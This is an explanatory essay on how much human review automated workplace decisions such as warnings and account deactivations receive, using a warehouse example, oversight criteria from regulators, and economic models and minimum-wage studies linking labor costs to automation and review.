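# Labor costs and human oversight: which decisions are handed to AI with the least review

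## What it means to hand a decision to AI, and what counts as oversight

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to do a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. Warehouses use it to set and track the pace of work, call centers to score conversations, and ride-hailing and delivery companies to hand out jobs and close accounts. Similar software sorts job applications and settles customers' refund claims. A person carefully reviews some of these decisions before they take effect, and others only if somebody complains.

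A researcher interviewed in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling?* says we currently associate algorithmic management with "low-wage, precarious jobs" such as ride-hail driving. According to a Guardian summary reprinted in Statewatch's *How algorithms rule our working lives*, the verdicts of hiring software "seem beyond dispute" even when wrong, and "tend to punish the poor". The summary makes two claims, one about how hard automated decisions are to contest and one about whom they affect. Either could be true without the other, and testing them requires carefully defined terms.

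### One warning at five levels of oversight

In a hypothetical warehouse, a handheld scanner counts the items each picker collects from the shelves. The target is 100 items an hour, and one picker averaged 71 last week. The shift supervisor must decide whether to issue a written warning, and three warnings mean dismissal. The scanner has no record of the broken lift that slowed everyone in the heavy-goods aisle for two days. A person could find out about the lift in about ten minutes by checking the rota and asking the picker.

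The company can divide this decision between software and supervisor in at least five ways:

1. Software informs. A screen shows the 71 next to the target, and the supervisor decides whether the number means anything.
2. Software recommends. The picker's name appears on a list of people to warn. The supervisor still has to write the warning, and can ignore the list.
3. A person approves each case. The software drafts the warning, which goes out when the supervisor presses a button.
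4. A person checks a sample. Warnings go out automatically, and the supervisor later examines one in twenty.
5. A person looks only after an appeal. Warnings go out automatically, and nobody opens the file unless the picker objects.

The biggest change in this list is from approving each case to checking a sample. When the supervisor has to approve each warning, none goes out if she does nothing, but once warnings go out by default, they stand unless she steps in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person who must approve a "gate" and a person who can only step in a "switch". They point out that this change is just one more step on an influential older scale, which ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At one level the computer acts if a person approves, and at the next it acts unless a person vetoes in time. The warehouse could adopt the veto version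 too, with warnings that go out at midnight unless the supervisor cancels them. The screen might look almost the same, but on a busy night, warnings she had no time to review would go out anyway.

Delegation means letting software make a decision, or prepare it so fully that a person only confirms it. A decision is always delegated when people check only a sample of cases or review only appeals. It is also delegated when a supervisor approves each case without looking at it or routinely copies the software's recommendations. An automated sanction is a warning, loss of shifts, suspension or dismissal triggered by software. The most serious automated sanction on platforms is deactivation, which closes or suspends a worker's account and ends their access to work.

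None of this requires AI; a rule such as "below 80 items an hour for three days, send a warning" fits in a spreadsheet. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* covers 15 uses, from scheduling to sanctions, and its definition includes tools that are "not necessarily AI-powered". *Algorithmic Management*, a European Commission paper, traces the business use of algorithms, meaning sets of rules, back to at least the 19th century. AI is involved when, for example, a model trained on past shifts predicts which pickers will fall behind, or an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions with tools) reads the shift notes, writes the warning and sends it.

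The law may treat the spreadsheet and the model differently. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on automated decision-making from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator. Under this guidance, a system that simply applies a rule a person has already set may not be making a decision of its own. For example, when a shop accepts only certain payment cards, the shop has made that choice and the till carries it out. The picker gets the same letter either way, but the distinction matters when gathering evidence, because figures on AI use leave out the spreadsheet rule, while figures on algorithmic management can include an ordinary time clock.

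### Real review, nominal review and recourse

Oversight means that a person checks automated decisions and has the time, information and authority to change them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight must be deliberate, with an organization assigning people to the role and training them for it. They consider it effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

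Each of the three conditions can fail separately. The supervisor may have 200 warnings to approve before the end of the shift. The screen may show the 71 and nothing about the lift. Head office may have told supervisors to stop cancelling warnings. In each case, the picker gets the warning even though a person is present. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

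In nominal review, a person signs off without really examining the case. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, calls this "ceremonial", and regulators call it rubber-stamping. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from hiring, in which a tool colors candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject the candidates. A single hiring round can therefore contain real review for some candidates and nominal review for others, and those who get nominal review have no way of telling.

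The ICO and California both offer criteria that an outsider could use to recognize real review. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the reviewer should assess the decision while this can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The guidance was still a draft when the consultation closed on May 29 (ICO, 2026). California's test, as summarized by the law firm Kegler Brown, requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

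One of the British examples is close to the picker's case. A clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. It does not accept spot checks, because no human is involved in the decisions that go unchecked. It also rejects the practice of a bank whose staff look at an automated credit limit only when the customer challenges it. By this standard, the software is still making the decisions when people review only a sample of cases or only appeals. When a supervisor approves each case, the involvement may or may not be meaningful, depending on what the supervisor actually does.

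Baum and Laux, by contrast, reserve the term "human oversight" for someone outside the routine process who is prepared and able to step in. They regard a person who must click "approve" every time as part of the process. In their view, well-run monitoring can protect people better than perfunctory approval.

Sample checks can reveal problems that no single file would show. A supervisor who pulls fifty warnings and finds that thirty came from the heavy-goods aisle can get the target changed. But the pickers in those files already have their warnings, so the check mostly protects future pickers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off: approving every case turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high, while reviewing aggregate results catches harm to individuals late.

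A company's own description of its process is weak evidence of human oversight. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that rules that exempt systems with a human role give companies a reason to claim a "human in the loop" and leave out what that human does.

The organization initiates oversight, whereas recourse is the means by which a person affected by a decision can have it explained, reconsidered or reversed. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), which covers work through digital platforms, includes human oversight among its purposes. *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), by Equinet, a network of equality bodies, lists the recourse the directive provides: a right to an explanation, a right to request a review, correction within two weeks if the decision infringed the worker's rights, and compensation where correction is impossible.

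Appeal-only review depends entirely on this kind of recourse, so it does not help a picker who does not know they can appeal or who thinks that appealing will annoy the supervisor.

### Three labor costs

"Labor cost" can refer to the pay of three different people, and arguments about automation often slide from one to another.

The picker's pay is relevant to whether a robot should do the picking, but it gives no direct reason to automate the warning, because a warning system doesn't replace the picker.

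When software issues the warnings, a company can save on the pay of the supervisors who used to decide them, because each supervisor can cover more pickers. Equitable Growth's *Automated and algorithmic management is already here* describes platforms that automate parts of middle management in this way and pass other parts on to workers and customers. Customers' ratings, for example, can feed into a driver's evaluation with no manager involved. People still make some of the decisions, but the company no longer pays for that work.

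The last is the pay of whoever would check the software, who may be the same supervisor, an HR officer or a contractor. This pay makes up most of the review cost, which is what the deciding organization spends to have a person check one decision. All the figures below are invented. Suppose a company's sites generate 1,000 warnings a week, a reviewer costs $30 an hour, and checking one warning properly takes ten minutes. The review cost is then $5.

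| What the reviewer does | Hours a week | Cost a week |
|---|---|---|
| Examines every case for ten minutes | 167 | $5,000 |
| Examines one case in twenty for ten minutes | 8.3 | $250 |
| Examines only appeals, if 2% of workers appeal | 3.3 | $100 |
| Approves every case in ten seconds | 2.8 | $83 |

The ten-second approval is the cheapest arrangement in the table, though on an organization chart it would look like the most thorough. A company that automates to save supervisors' time also has a motive to review lightly, because much of the saving disappears if the same supervisors examine every warning properly. Review can also involve costs beyond reviewers' wages. *LAAF* says that effective review depends partly on an institution's willingness to bear the cost of an override. If the supervisor cancels the warning, somebody may have to explain the cancellation or fix the lift.

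These costs can have opposite effects on the case for automation in the same building. Low wages for pickers weaken the case for robots, while a well-paid supervisor with a hundred pickers to watch strengthens the case for automated warnings.

### Low visibility

The phrase comes from the study of policing. Goldstein (1998), in *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process*, first published in 1960, used it for officers' decisions not to enforce the law against someone. These decisions largely determine the outer limit of law enforcement, yet they are "seldom the subject of review".

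At work, low-visibility decisions are small, numerous and seen by few people outside the firm. A warning letter to a picker is rarely worth a lawyer's fee to contest, but a thousand such letters a week can change how a whole workforce behaves. Each picker sees only one letter and has no way to compare it with the others. Equitable Growth notes that American employers often use such technology in ways that researchers and regulators find hard to track, and that employers generally have no duty to disclose these uses.

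Low visibility often accompanies low pay, but it also occurs where pay is high. A law firm's decisions on its partners' expense claims, for example, are small, numerous and invisible from outside. If warehouse decisions turn out to get little review, their size and number might explain that just as well as low wages do. Because nobody outside sees these decisions, a lack of recorded complaints is weak evidence that anyone checks them well.

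### The claim in three parts

The suspicion about low-paid work combines three statements:

- Low-paid settings get automated decisions first.
- Oversight and recourse are weakest there.
- Labor cost is the reason.

Testing the statement about arrival means comparing low-paid and well-paid work at the same date and counting the decisions that software makes or effectively makes. Earlier or more frequent delegation in low-paid work would support the statement, and equal or earlier delegation in well-paid work would count against it. Counting the people who use AI is a poor substitute, because a programmer may have an AI system write code all day without any software deciding anything about the programmer, while the picker never uses an AI tool and receives three automated warnings. "Low-paid setting" also needs a definition, because a decision about a low-paid person may have taken a well-paid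 person's time.

The claim about oversight concerns decisions that organizations have already delegated to AI, and a fair comparison would hold the stakes roughly equal. The claim gains support if reviewers in low-paid settings examine a smaller share of cases, spend less time on each or have less authority to change the outcome, or if appeals are slower or missing. Equally thin review of decisions about well-paid people, or of decisions that highly paid professionals used to make, would count against it. The share of decisions that reviewers reverse is the obvious measure, but it can mislead, because a reversal rate of 1% could mean that the software is accurate or that the supervisor never looks. Telling these apart requires re-examining the cases independently, or planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

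Evidence that labor costs lead companies to delegate decisions to AI or review them less has to come mainly from changes in those costs. If companies delegate more or review less after the minimum wage or the cost of reviewers rises for reasons unrelated to the software, that supports the explanation, at least for the cost that rose. The explanation is weaker if companies change nothing, or if another factor explains the pattern equally well. For example, scanners may make warehouse picking easy to count, the cases may be nearly identical, or there may be no union objection or legal requirement for review.

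One rival explanation is hard to rule out because it is also tied to low pay. A company may skimp on review because wrongly dismissing a picker costs it little when a replacement is easy to find. From outside, this looks the same as skimping because reviewers are expensive. A large fall in the price of review would help separate the two. Checking should increase if reviewers' pay was the obstacle, but barely change if the company never had much to lose by warning the wrong picker.

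## What economic models predict about automation and about checking

Economists usually treat a business as a collection of tasks that either a worker or a machine can do. Valenzuela-Stookey (2025), in *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, traces this approach to 1951 and credits Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo with starting the modern work on automation in 2018. In the simplest version, a company automates a task when the machine costs less per unit of output than the worker. The worker's cost per unit is the hourly wage divided by hourly output.

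The dollar figures in this section are invented. Suppose the warehouse picker earns $20 an hour and picks 100 items in that time, so each item costs 20 cents in wages. A robot that picks an item for 25 cents is not worth buying. If the wage rises to $30 and output stays at 100, each item costs 30 cents and the robot is cheaper. But if the company pays $30 to someone who picks 150 items, the cost is still 20 cents. High pay therefore encourages automation only when output doesn't rise proportionally, and low pay discourages automation.

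*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) applies similar reasoning to whole countries. In its model, only highly productive countries adopt inventions that save labor but need more capital, which widens the gap between them and other countries. Zeira's later paper, *Machines as Engines of Growth*, describes a feedback loop in which high wages encourage companies to use machines and industrialization then raises wages. If wages were the only factor, companies would automate low-paid work last.

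### Jobs that pay more than the alternative

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) shows that automation targets tasks with high rents. A worker earns a "rent" when a job pays more than the worker's opportunity cost, which is roughly what the same person could earn elsewhere.

Suppose a company has two jobs that need the same kind of worker, who could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. One job pays $20 an hour, and the other pays $30 because of a union contract. A machine could do either job for $27 an hour. The company automates only the $30 job and saves $3 an hour, while the displaced worker loses $10. The economy has spent $27 to free up an hour of labor worth $20, so it ends up poorer even though the company gains. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this kind of inefficiency offset 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation in the United States between 1980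 and 2016.

Even a low-paid job can carry a rent. Valenzuela-Stookey notes that minimum-wage rules, like bargaining power, can hold wages above workers' opportunity costs. A picker who earns a legal minimum of $20 but would have accepted $15 has a rent of $5. The result therefore predicts automation wherever wages exceed workers' opportunity costs, whatever the level of pay. Studies of minimum-wage increases can test this prediction.

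### Decisions about low-paid workers

Applying the same comparison to a warning means counting the supervisor as the "worker" and one decision as the unit. A supervisor who earns $42 an hour and spends ten minutes on each warning costs $7 per warning.

The software's cost per decision depends heavily on volume. If a warning system costs $100,000 a year to license, set up and maintain, a company that issues 1,000 warnings a week pays about $1.92 for each, so it saves money by automating. If a law firm could buy a system at the same price to set 40 partners' bonuses a year, each decision would cost $2,500. Deciding by hand would cost $1,800 if three partners who earn $300 an hour spent two hours on each bonus. The law firm would therefore lose money by automating, even though its decision-makers cost more than 250 times as much per decision as the warehouse supervisor.

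This gives a reason to expect decisions about low-paid workers to be automated early, because large workforces doing similar jobs generate many similar decisions, and many such workforces happen to be low-paid. Their pay isn't itself the cause, so the same reasoning applies to a recruiter who sorts thousands of applications for a few well-paid graduate jobs.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated how much volume matters for computer vision, software that interprets images. They examined 420 tasks in 263 occupations and used a survey of 3,778 experts that covered, among other things, how accurate the software would need to be. When each company had to cover the development costs alone, work accounting for only about 11% of the pay for these tasks was worth automating. The share rose sharply when one service could supply every company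 that performed the task. A vendor that sells bonus software to thousands of law firms could therefore reverse the result of the law firm calculation above.

Li and colleagues also found that companies often do best by automating only part of a task. Getting from good to near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive, so it is cheaper to have people handle what the software can't. This keeps people involved only if the task requires more accuracy than the software provides. If a company accepts that 4% of the warnings it sends out are wrong, there is nothing left for a person to do.

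Another saving comes from linking automated steps. In *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025) model work as a sequence of steps. In what they call an AI chain, AI performs several consecutive steps and a person checks only the final output. A company might even automate a step that a person does better, because stopping for human input mid-chain would cost more.

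A warning could easily become such a chain of four steps: software reads the scans, calculates the rate, compares it with the target and drafts the letter. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chain is right about 81% of the time. Demirer and colleagues assume that the person and the AI repeat the work until it succeeds, which requires the person to recognize failure. She might not recognize it in the case of the broken lift, because the letter correctly reports 71 items against a target of 100 and the mistake is an omission in the first step.

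### Monitoring in place of higher pay

Economists have an older reason to expect software in low-paid workplaces, where it would manage workers rather than replace them. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz set out the classic argument in 1984. An employer can't see everything a worker does, so some workers will slack off unless they fear losing their jobs. They fear this only if the job is better than their alternative. The employer can increase that fear by paying more or by catching a larger share of those who slack off.

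Suppose slacking is worth $20 a week to a picker, and a picker who slacks has a 10% chance of being caught and dismissed that week. The threat of dismissal deters slacking only if losing the job would cost the picker at least $200. If scanners raise the chance to 50%, a loss of $40 is enough, so the employer can offer a job that is barely better than the picker's next best option.

Acemoglu and Andrew Newman extended this reasoning in 2002 by letting employers choose how much to monitor. In their model, employers monitor less when wages are higher, whether because of regulation, unions or strong demand for labor. Cheap monitoring software should then appeal most to employers who don't want to pay more. This supports the suspicion that algorithmic management reaches low-paid work early, even though the task model predicts that robots will be slow to do so.

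Heavy monitoring of workers doesn't imply any oversight of the software that monitors them. In the Shapiro–Stiglitz model, nobody who works hard loses a job for slacking, so there are no mistakes to oversee. If mistakes give diligent pickers a 10% chance of dismissal, while slackers have a 50% chance, working hard lowers the risk by only 40 percentage points, and the job must be worth $50 more than the alternative to motivate them, instead of $40. If diligent pickers' risk rises to 40%, the figure is back to $200 and the scanners make no difference. An employer therefore has some reason to correct mistakes even when it can replace workers easily. But this reason depends on pickers noticing how often the system is wrong, which is hard when each sees only their own letters.

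The reviewer's effort is also hard to observe. Head office can see that a supervisor approved a warning but not whether she thought about it. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model work like this, where an employer can't write careful effort into a contract. They assume that AI makes adequate work much easier and careful work only slightly easier. The employer then has to pay more to get careful work, and may accept less careful work instead.

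Their model can be applied to a supervisor who handles a batch of warnings, where a good result is worth $60 to the company. Careful work always produces a good result, and minimal effort does so 70% of the time. The company pays only for good results.

- Before AI, careful work costs the supervisor $10 in effort and minimal work $4. To make care worthwhile, the company must pay her the $6 difference divided by the 30% chance that minimal effort fails, which is $20. That leaves it $40. Minimal work would leave it $38, so it pays for care.
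- With AI drafting the letters, careful work costs her $9.50 and minimal work $2. Care now requires $25 in pay and leaves the company $35, while minimal work leaves it $40. It settles for minimal work.

The company earns $40 either way. The supervisor used to come out $10 ahead but now only breaks even (assuming she has no better option elsewhere), and 30% of batches go wrong. This happens even though nobody is lazy or trusts the software too much. The result depends on the assumption that AI helps minimal work more than careful work. Fahn and colleagues support it with studies of writing and customer support, so it remains an assumption for the review of warnings. It is plausible there, because a drafted letter saves the supervisor the typing but not the trip to ask about the lift.

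### When a company gains from checking

Suppose the company could get careful review simply by paying for the time. Whether it gains from doing so depends on four quantities. Review pays when

**error rate × share of errors caught × the company's loss per error > review cost.**

The examples below assume that software wrongly dismisses people in 4% of cases and that a reviewer catches half of these errors. The reviewer earns $36 an hour and spends ten minutes on each case, so a review costs $6. The examples differ only in how much a wrongful dismissal costs the company.

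| Who is dismissed | Company's loss per error | Expected saving per review | Does a $6 review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee who is expensive to replace | $3,000 | $60 | Yes |
| A contractor whom the company replaces from a waiting list | $100 | $2 | No |
| The same contractor, with a 25% chance of a $5,000 legal award | $1,350 | $27 | Yes |

The software, the reviewer and the error rate are the same in every row. With these numbers, review saves the company money once an error costs it more than $300. For the contractor, a 4% chance of the $5,000 award would reach that point.

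The table leaves out the contractor's own loss. If a wrongful dismissal costs the contractor $4,000 in income, a $6 review saves the contractor and the company a combined $82 on average. The company still has no reason to pay for the review, because only $2 of that saving goes to the company. In this example, the contractor's loss affects the decision only through the law, which turns part of the loss into a cost for the company. A strike or a scandal could do the same, but neither is likely over one closed account.

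The rule also helps tell expensive reviewers from replaceable workers. If the price of review falls from $6 to $3, nothing changes for the contractor without legal protection, because the company would start checking only below $2. A study that found no response to a moderate fall in the price of review would therefore show only that errors cost the company less than the new price, not that price is irrelevant.

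Three complications matter in practice:

- **Reviewers make mistakes too.** If a reviewer wrongly reverses 2% of the correct dismissals, and each reversal costs the company $50, the cost of review rises by almost a dollar per case.
- **The company may not know the error rate.** It has to examine some cases properly to find out whether 4% or 14% are wrong. A company that starts out believing its software is accurate may never collect the evidence that would change its mind.
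- **A signature may have value of its own.** Suppose that a person's approval, however hasty, cuts the chance of a legal award from 25% to 5%. That saves the company $40 per case on average, even if the person catches no errors at all. Ten seconds of that person's time costs ten cents. A legal rule that gives credit for the signature thus creates a strong incentive for nominal review.

### Verification as a bottleneck

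Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar comparison to the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) They argue that AI is making work cheap to produce, while checking the work stays expensive because it takes experienced people's time.

The model sorts tasks using two tests. Companies automate a task if the machine costs less than the wage, and they can afford to check the result if checking costs less than a "verification budget", the most they are willing to pay. Tasks that pass both tests are in the "Safe Industrial Zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check are in the "Runaway Risk Zone", where companies have an incentive to use AI without checking it.

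The cost of checking is the reviewer's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to learn how the work turned out, and divided by the reviewer's experience. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while an investor in start-ups may wait years. Experience speeds up checking but also raises the reviewer's wage, and if the wage rises faster than the speed, the most experienced reviewers are the most expensive per check. In that case, the hardest work to oversee is expert work with slow results, such as corporate strategy. This is nearly the opposite of the suspicion that oversight is weakest in low-paid settings.

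The warehouse example shows that this conclusion depends on using waiting time to measure how hard a decision is to check. That measure is reasonable for an investment but poor for a warning. The picker's warning should be easy to check, because the reviewer can immediately look at the rota and ask about the lift. But if nobody asks, the truth may never emerge, because a wrongly dismissed picker leaves and the company's records show a slow worker who is gone.

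The core model also has a single verification budget for all tasks, which Catalini and colleagues take as given. In the table above, the company would pay up to $60 to check the employee's dismissal and up to $2 to check the contractor's. With a review cost of $6, the employee's case falls in the safe zone and the contractor's in the risky one, although the work of checking is identical. An extension partly addresses this by letting companies choose their budgets. Budgets rise with the liability a company faces and fall toward the minimum when nobody makes the company pay for failures. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to hire expert reviewers in fields such as healthcare, finance and defense, where failures are costly or regulators are strict. With that extension, the model allows for thin oversight of a strategist's work, because checking it costs too much, and of a contractor's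 dismissal, because an error costs the company too little.

The core model uses the same wage in both of its tests, as the pay that automation saves and as the reviewer's pay. When that wage rises, companies automate more and can afford less checking. Using one wage fits cases where the supervisor who would otherwise make the decisions also reviews the software's decisions.

Catalini and colleagues count only verified AI work as productive, which is too strict from the company's point of view. If 96 of every 100 unchecked dismissals are correct by the company's own standards, it benefits from those 96, which is why it might accept the other four.

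They also warn against using AI to check AI, because two similar systems may miss the same errors. A second model that reads the same scanner data would have no information about the lift either. Suppose such a check costs one cent and catches 5% of errors. For the contractor without legal protection, it saves the company 20 cents per case, far more than it costs. The company could then truthfully report that it checks every dismissal, even though 95% of the errors remain.

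### The reviewer's own calculation

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, start from the person who does the checking. In their model, an employee can do a task by hand, give it to AI and accept the result, or give it to AI and check. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. What checking is worth to her is the "verification surplus":

**error rate × share of errors caught × (her stake × her own success rate − her cost of redoing the task) − her cost of checking.**

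This is close to the company's checking rule, but it allows for the effort of redoing the task and for the chance that the employee gets it wrong too. The main difference is that it counts her own stake rather than the company's loss, meaning how much better off she is when the task succeeds than when it fails.

In the paper's main illustration, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the employee 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the institution, which bears only 30% of the cost of her effort. If doing the task by hand costs an employee 2 units and her first bit of checking effort catches errors at a rate of only 0.3 per unit, each unit of that effort brings her about 0.9 units of benefit and costs her 1. It is therefore rational for her not to check at all. The institution would gain about 2 units from the same effort at a cost of 0.3,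 so it gets much less checking than it wants.

Better AI can make this worse. Consider another poor checker, for whom doing the task by hand costs only 1 unit. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she does the work herself. If it improves to 70%, she gives it every task and checks nothing, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. The switch is abrupt because her benefit changes linearly with the share of work she delegates, so she does best by delegating everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the amount of delegation, the change becomes gradual but is still harmful.

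Other versions of the model resemble the three ways oversight can fail. When time is limited, some employees switch from doing the work themselves to delegating it without checking, like a supervisor who has 200 warnings to approve before the end of the shift. Employees who overestimate the AI also delegate more than they should. Rewarding employees for checking helps only if the institution can observe the checking, the same difficulty that Fahn and colleagues describe.

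Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data from a clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts' findings in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. They infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The percentages correspond to 17, 15 and 14 correct cases, so the estimate rests on the clinician with AI getting one more case right than the AI alone. The example shows how to fit the model to data, but the sample is far too small to show how well clinicians check AI. It is still a reminder that review can be weak in highly paid work.

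Several of the paper's assumptions are doubtful for the warehouse. In the model, the employee decides whether to use AI, but head office usually makes that choice for the supervisor, who decides only how hard to check. The model also assumes that reviewers catch errors and never reverse a correct result. The authors excluded the cases, about 4.9% of the data, in which the clinician appeared to override a correct AI finding. Experiments can show how often reviewers reverse correct results.

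The most important assumption is that the institution has more at stake than the employee, after discounting her costs. That is reasonable for a hospital, because a missed diagnosis can expose it to large losses. It may be false for a company that can replace a contractor for $100. A supervisor who knows the contractor might care more about a wrongful dismissal than the company does. Paying her to care about the company's interests would then reduce checking. The model leaves out the person affected by the decision, so neither party's calculation includes the contractor's lost income.

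### Which costs matter for which question

In these models, early automation of decisions depends on the time of the people who would otherwise make them, and on how many similar decisions share the cost of the software. Weak oversight depends on what a review costs compared with what an error costs the company. A change in one kind of labor cost can therefore affect automation and oversight differently:

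| What changes | Effect on automating warnings | Effect on reviewing them |
|---|---|---|
| Pickers' pay rises | No direct saving from automating them; less need to monitor pickers closely | Unclear; a longer waiting list for better-paid jobs would make errors cheaper for the company |
| Supervisors' pay rises | More automation | Less review, if supervisors are also the reviewers |
| Pickers become harder to replace | Little direct effect | More review |
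| Legal awards become more likely | Less automation, because errors and review add to its cost | More review, possibly nominal |

The most common natural experiment, a rise in the minimum wage, changes the pickers' pay. It can show whether companies automate more when labor is expensive, but it provides little evidence about whether oversight is weak because reviewers are expensive. Testing that would require a change in reviewers' pay or in what a wrongful warning costs the company.

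## What happens to automation when wages rise

Companies in high-wage areas may own more robots because they make different products or employ differently trained people. To isolate the effect of labor cost, researchers look for cases where wages rise for an outside reason, most often a new minimum wage. *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* (Dai and Qiu, 2024) credits the economist George Stigler with suggesting in 1946 that employers might respond to a minimum wage by changing how they produce things.

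Early evidence was indirect. Grace Lordan and David Neumark asked whether minimum wages push employers away from workers whose jobs machines can easily do. Their examples, in a summary for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, include supermarkets that replace cashiers with self-service checkouts. According to Dai and Qiu, Lordan and Neumark's 2018 paper found that automatable jobs made up a smaller share of low-wage employment after state minimum wages rose. That is consistent with automation, but the share would also fall if supermarkets closed some tills and let the lines grow.

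### Robots on both sides of a state border

Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, measured robot adoption by linking US Census data on manufacturers to records of robot imports from 1992 to 2021. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, reports that the data cover about 240,000 manufacturers with one plant each. A firm counts as an adopter once it starts importing robots from suppliers in Japan, Germany or Switzerland.

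When the minimum wage rises by 10%, robot adoption rises by about 8% relative to its mean, which is much less than 8 percentage points because few firms have robots. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023) cites a 2018 survey of more than 850,000 American firms, of which 1.3% used robotics.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer to compare firms in counties that touch the same state border from opposite sides. These firms have similar customers and hire from similar labor markets, but different minimum wages apply to them. The simplest version of the method compares changes. In this invented example, the numbers are firms per 10,000 that adopt robots in a year:

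| Side of the border | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage rises by 10% | 90 | 114 | +24 |
| Minimum wage stays the same | 90 | 106 | +16 |

Adoption rose on both sides, perhaps because robots got cheaper, and this shared rise accounts for 16 of the new adopters. The method attributes the other 8 to the minimum wage. The four rates average 100 per 10,000 firms, so the effect is 8% of the mean.

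In the real data, the border comparison gave an estimate of 8.4%, according to Lichtenberg, and the result held after controlling for firms' size, age and industry and for state laws that weaken unions. The estimate for whole states was very similar. If differences between distant parts of the country had produced the state-level result, it should have shrunk when only neighbors were compared.

The study doesn't track the workers, so it doesn't show whether anyone lost a job because of the robots. Co-author Robert Seamans says in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the findings do not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful.

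### What could mislead the border comparison

The method is best known from a dispute about restaurant jobs. In *Minimum Wage Effects Across State Borders*, Dube, Lester and Reich (2010) compared every pair of neighboring US counties on opposite sides of a state border and found that higher minimum wages did not reduce employment. They argued that older methods had found false job losses because employment trends already differed across regions.

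But neighboring counties don't always share a local economy. *What's Across the Border?* repeats the restaurant study using commuting zones (areas within which people typically travel to work) that cross state lines. This reverses the finding of no effect on jobs, and the paper attributes the difference to bias in pairs whose counties are in different commuting zones. Dube and colleagues have published a reply. The dispute also matters for robots, because if minimum wages tended to rise where business was already growing faster, that growth could explain some of the robot purchases.

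The wage increase may also force manufacturers just across the border to raise pay, to stop their workers from commuting to better-paid jobs. Those manufacturers then have their own reason to buy robots, so comparing the two sides understates the effect of the increase. Dai and Qiu checked for such spillovers in their study of spending on information technology and found no significant ones, but they studied shops, hotels and restaurants rather than manufacturers.

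Robots also cluster geographically. Brynjolfsson, Buffington and Goldschlag identified "Robot Hubs", places with far more robots than their industries and manufacturing employment would predict. Hubs tend to have higher union membership and more robot integrators, the companies that fit robots into production lines. A hub that was always on one side of the border causes little bias, because the method compares changes. But a hub that forms on one side just as the minimum wage rises there could make the wage's effect look larger than it is.

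Import records are an imperfect measure of robot use. Deng and colleagues note that the records can misclassify goods and miss resales within a country. A manufacturer that buys its robot from an American dealer would not appear as an importer, while the dealer might. These errors matter most if they change with the minimum wage, for instance if new integrators open where wages rise and import robots for their customers.

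None of these objections gives a strong reason to think the true effect is zero. Lichtenberg summarizes studies from other countries that also found more automation after minimum wages rose. In China, a 10% higher minimum wage made robot adoption more likely between 2008 and 2012, especially at private and highly productive firms. In Turkey, medium-sized and large firms used more robots after the minimum wage rose 33.5% in 2016.

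### Germany's first national minimum wage

Germany introduced its first national minimum wage, €8.50 an hour, in January 2015. Deng and colleagues used a survey to compare plants that reported raising wages because of the law with plants that didn't, since the law applied nationwide and they couldn't compare regions across an internal border. The survey included direct questions about robots, which avoids the problems with import records.

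Manufacturing plants that had to raise wages were 3 percentage points more likely to adopt robots by 2018, after controlling for size, exports and other characteristics. That is a large difference, given that the share of all German manufacturing plants with robots rose only from about 5% to 8% between 2014 and 2018. But the evidence is weak. With fewer controls, the difference was about half as large and could easily have been due to chance, although an analysis that split the period in two gave a firmer result. There was no difference outside manufacturing. Deng and colleagues call their findings correlational, since plants that paid less than €8.50 probably differed from other plants in many ways.

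In a doctoral dissertation, *Advanced Technology Adoption*, Plümpe (2024) found that German manufacturing plants with higher average pay were less likely to add robots. Plümpe then split pay into what workers would earn at any employer and the premium their own employer pays on top. Plants with a higher premium were *more* likely to add robots, by 2 to 3 percentage points for a typical difference between plants. This link appeared only after Plümpe excluded plants buying their first safety-caged robots, which are expensive to install.

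The split fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that firms tend to automate jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. A plant that pays machine operators more than its competitors do can save money by replacing them with robots, but a plant full of well-paid engineers may have little work that robots can do. Plümpe calls the evidence descriptive, and it covers mainly large plants that survived for more than a decade.

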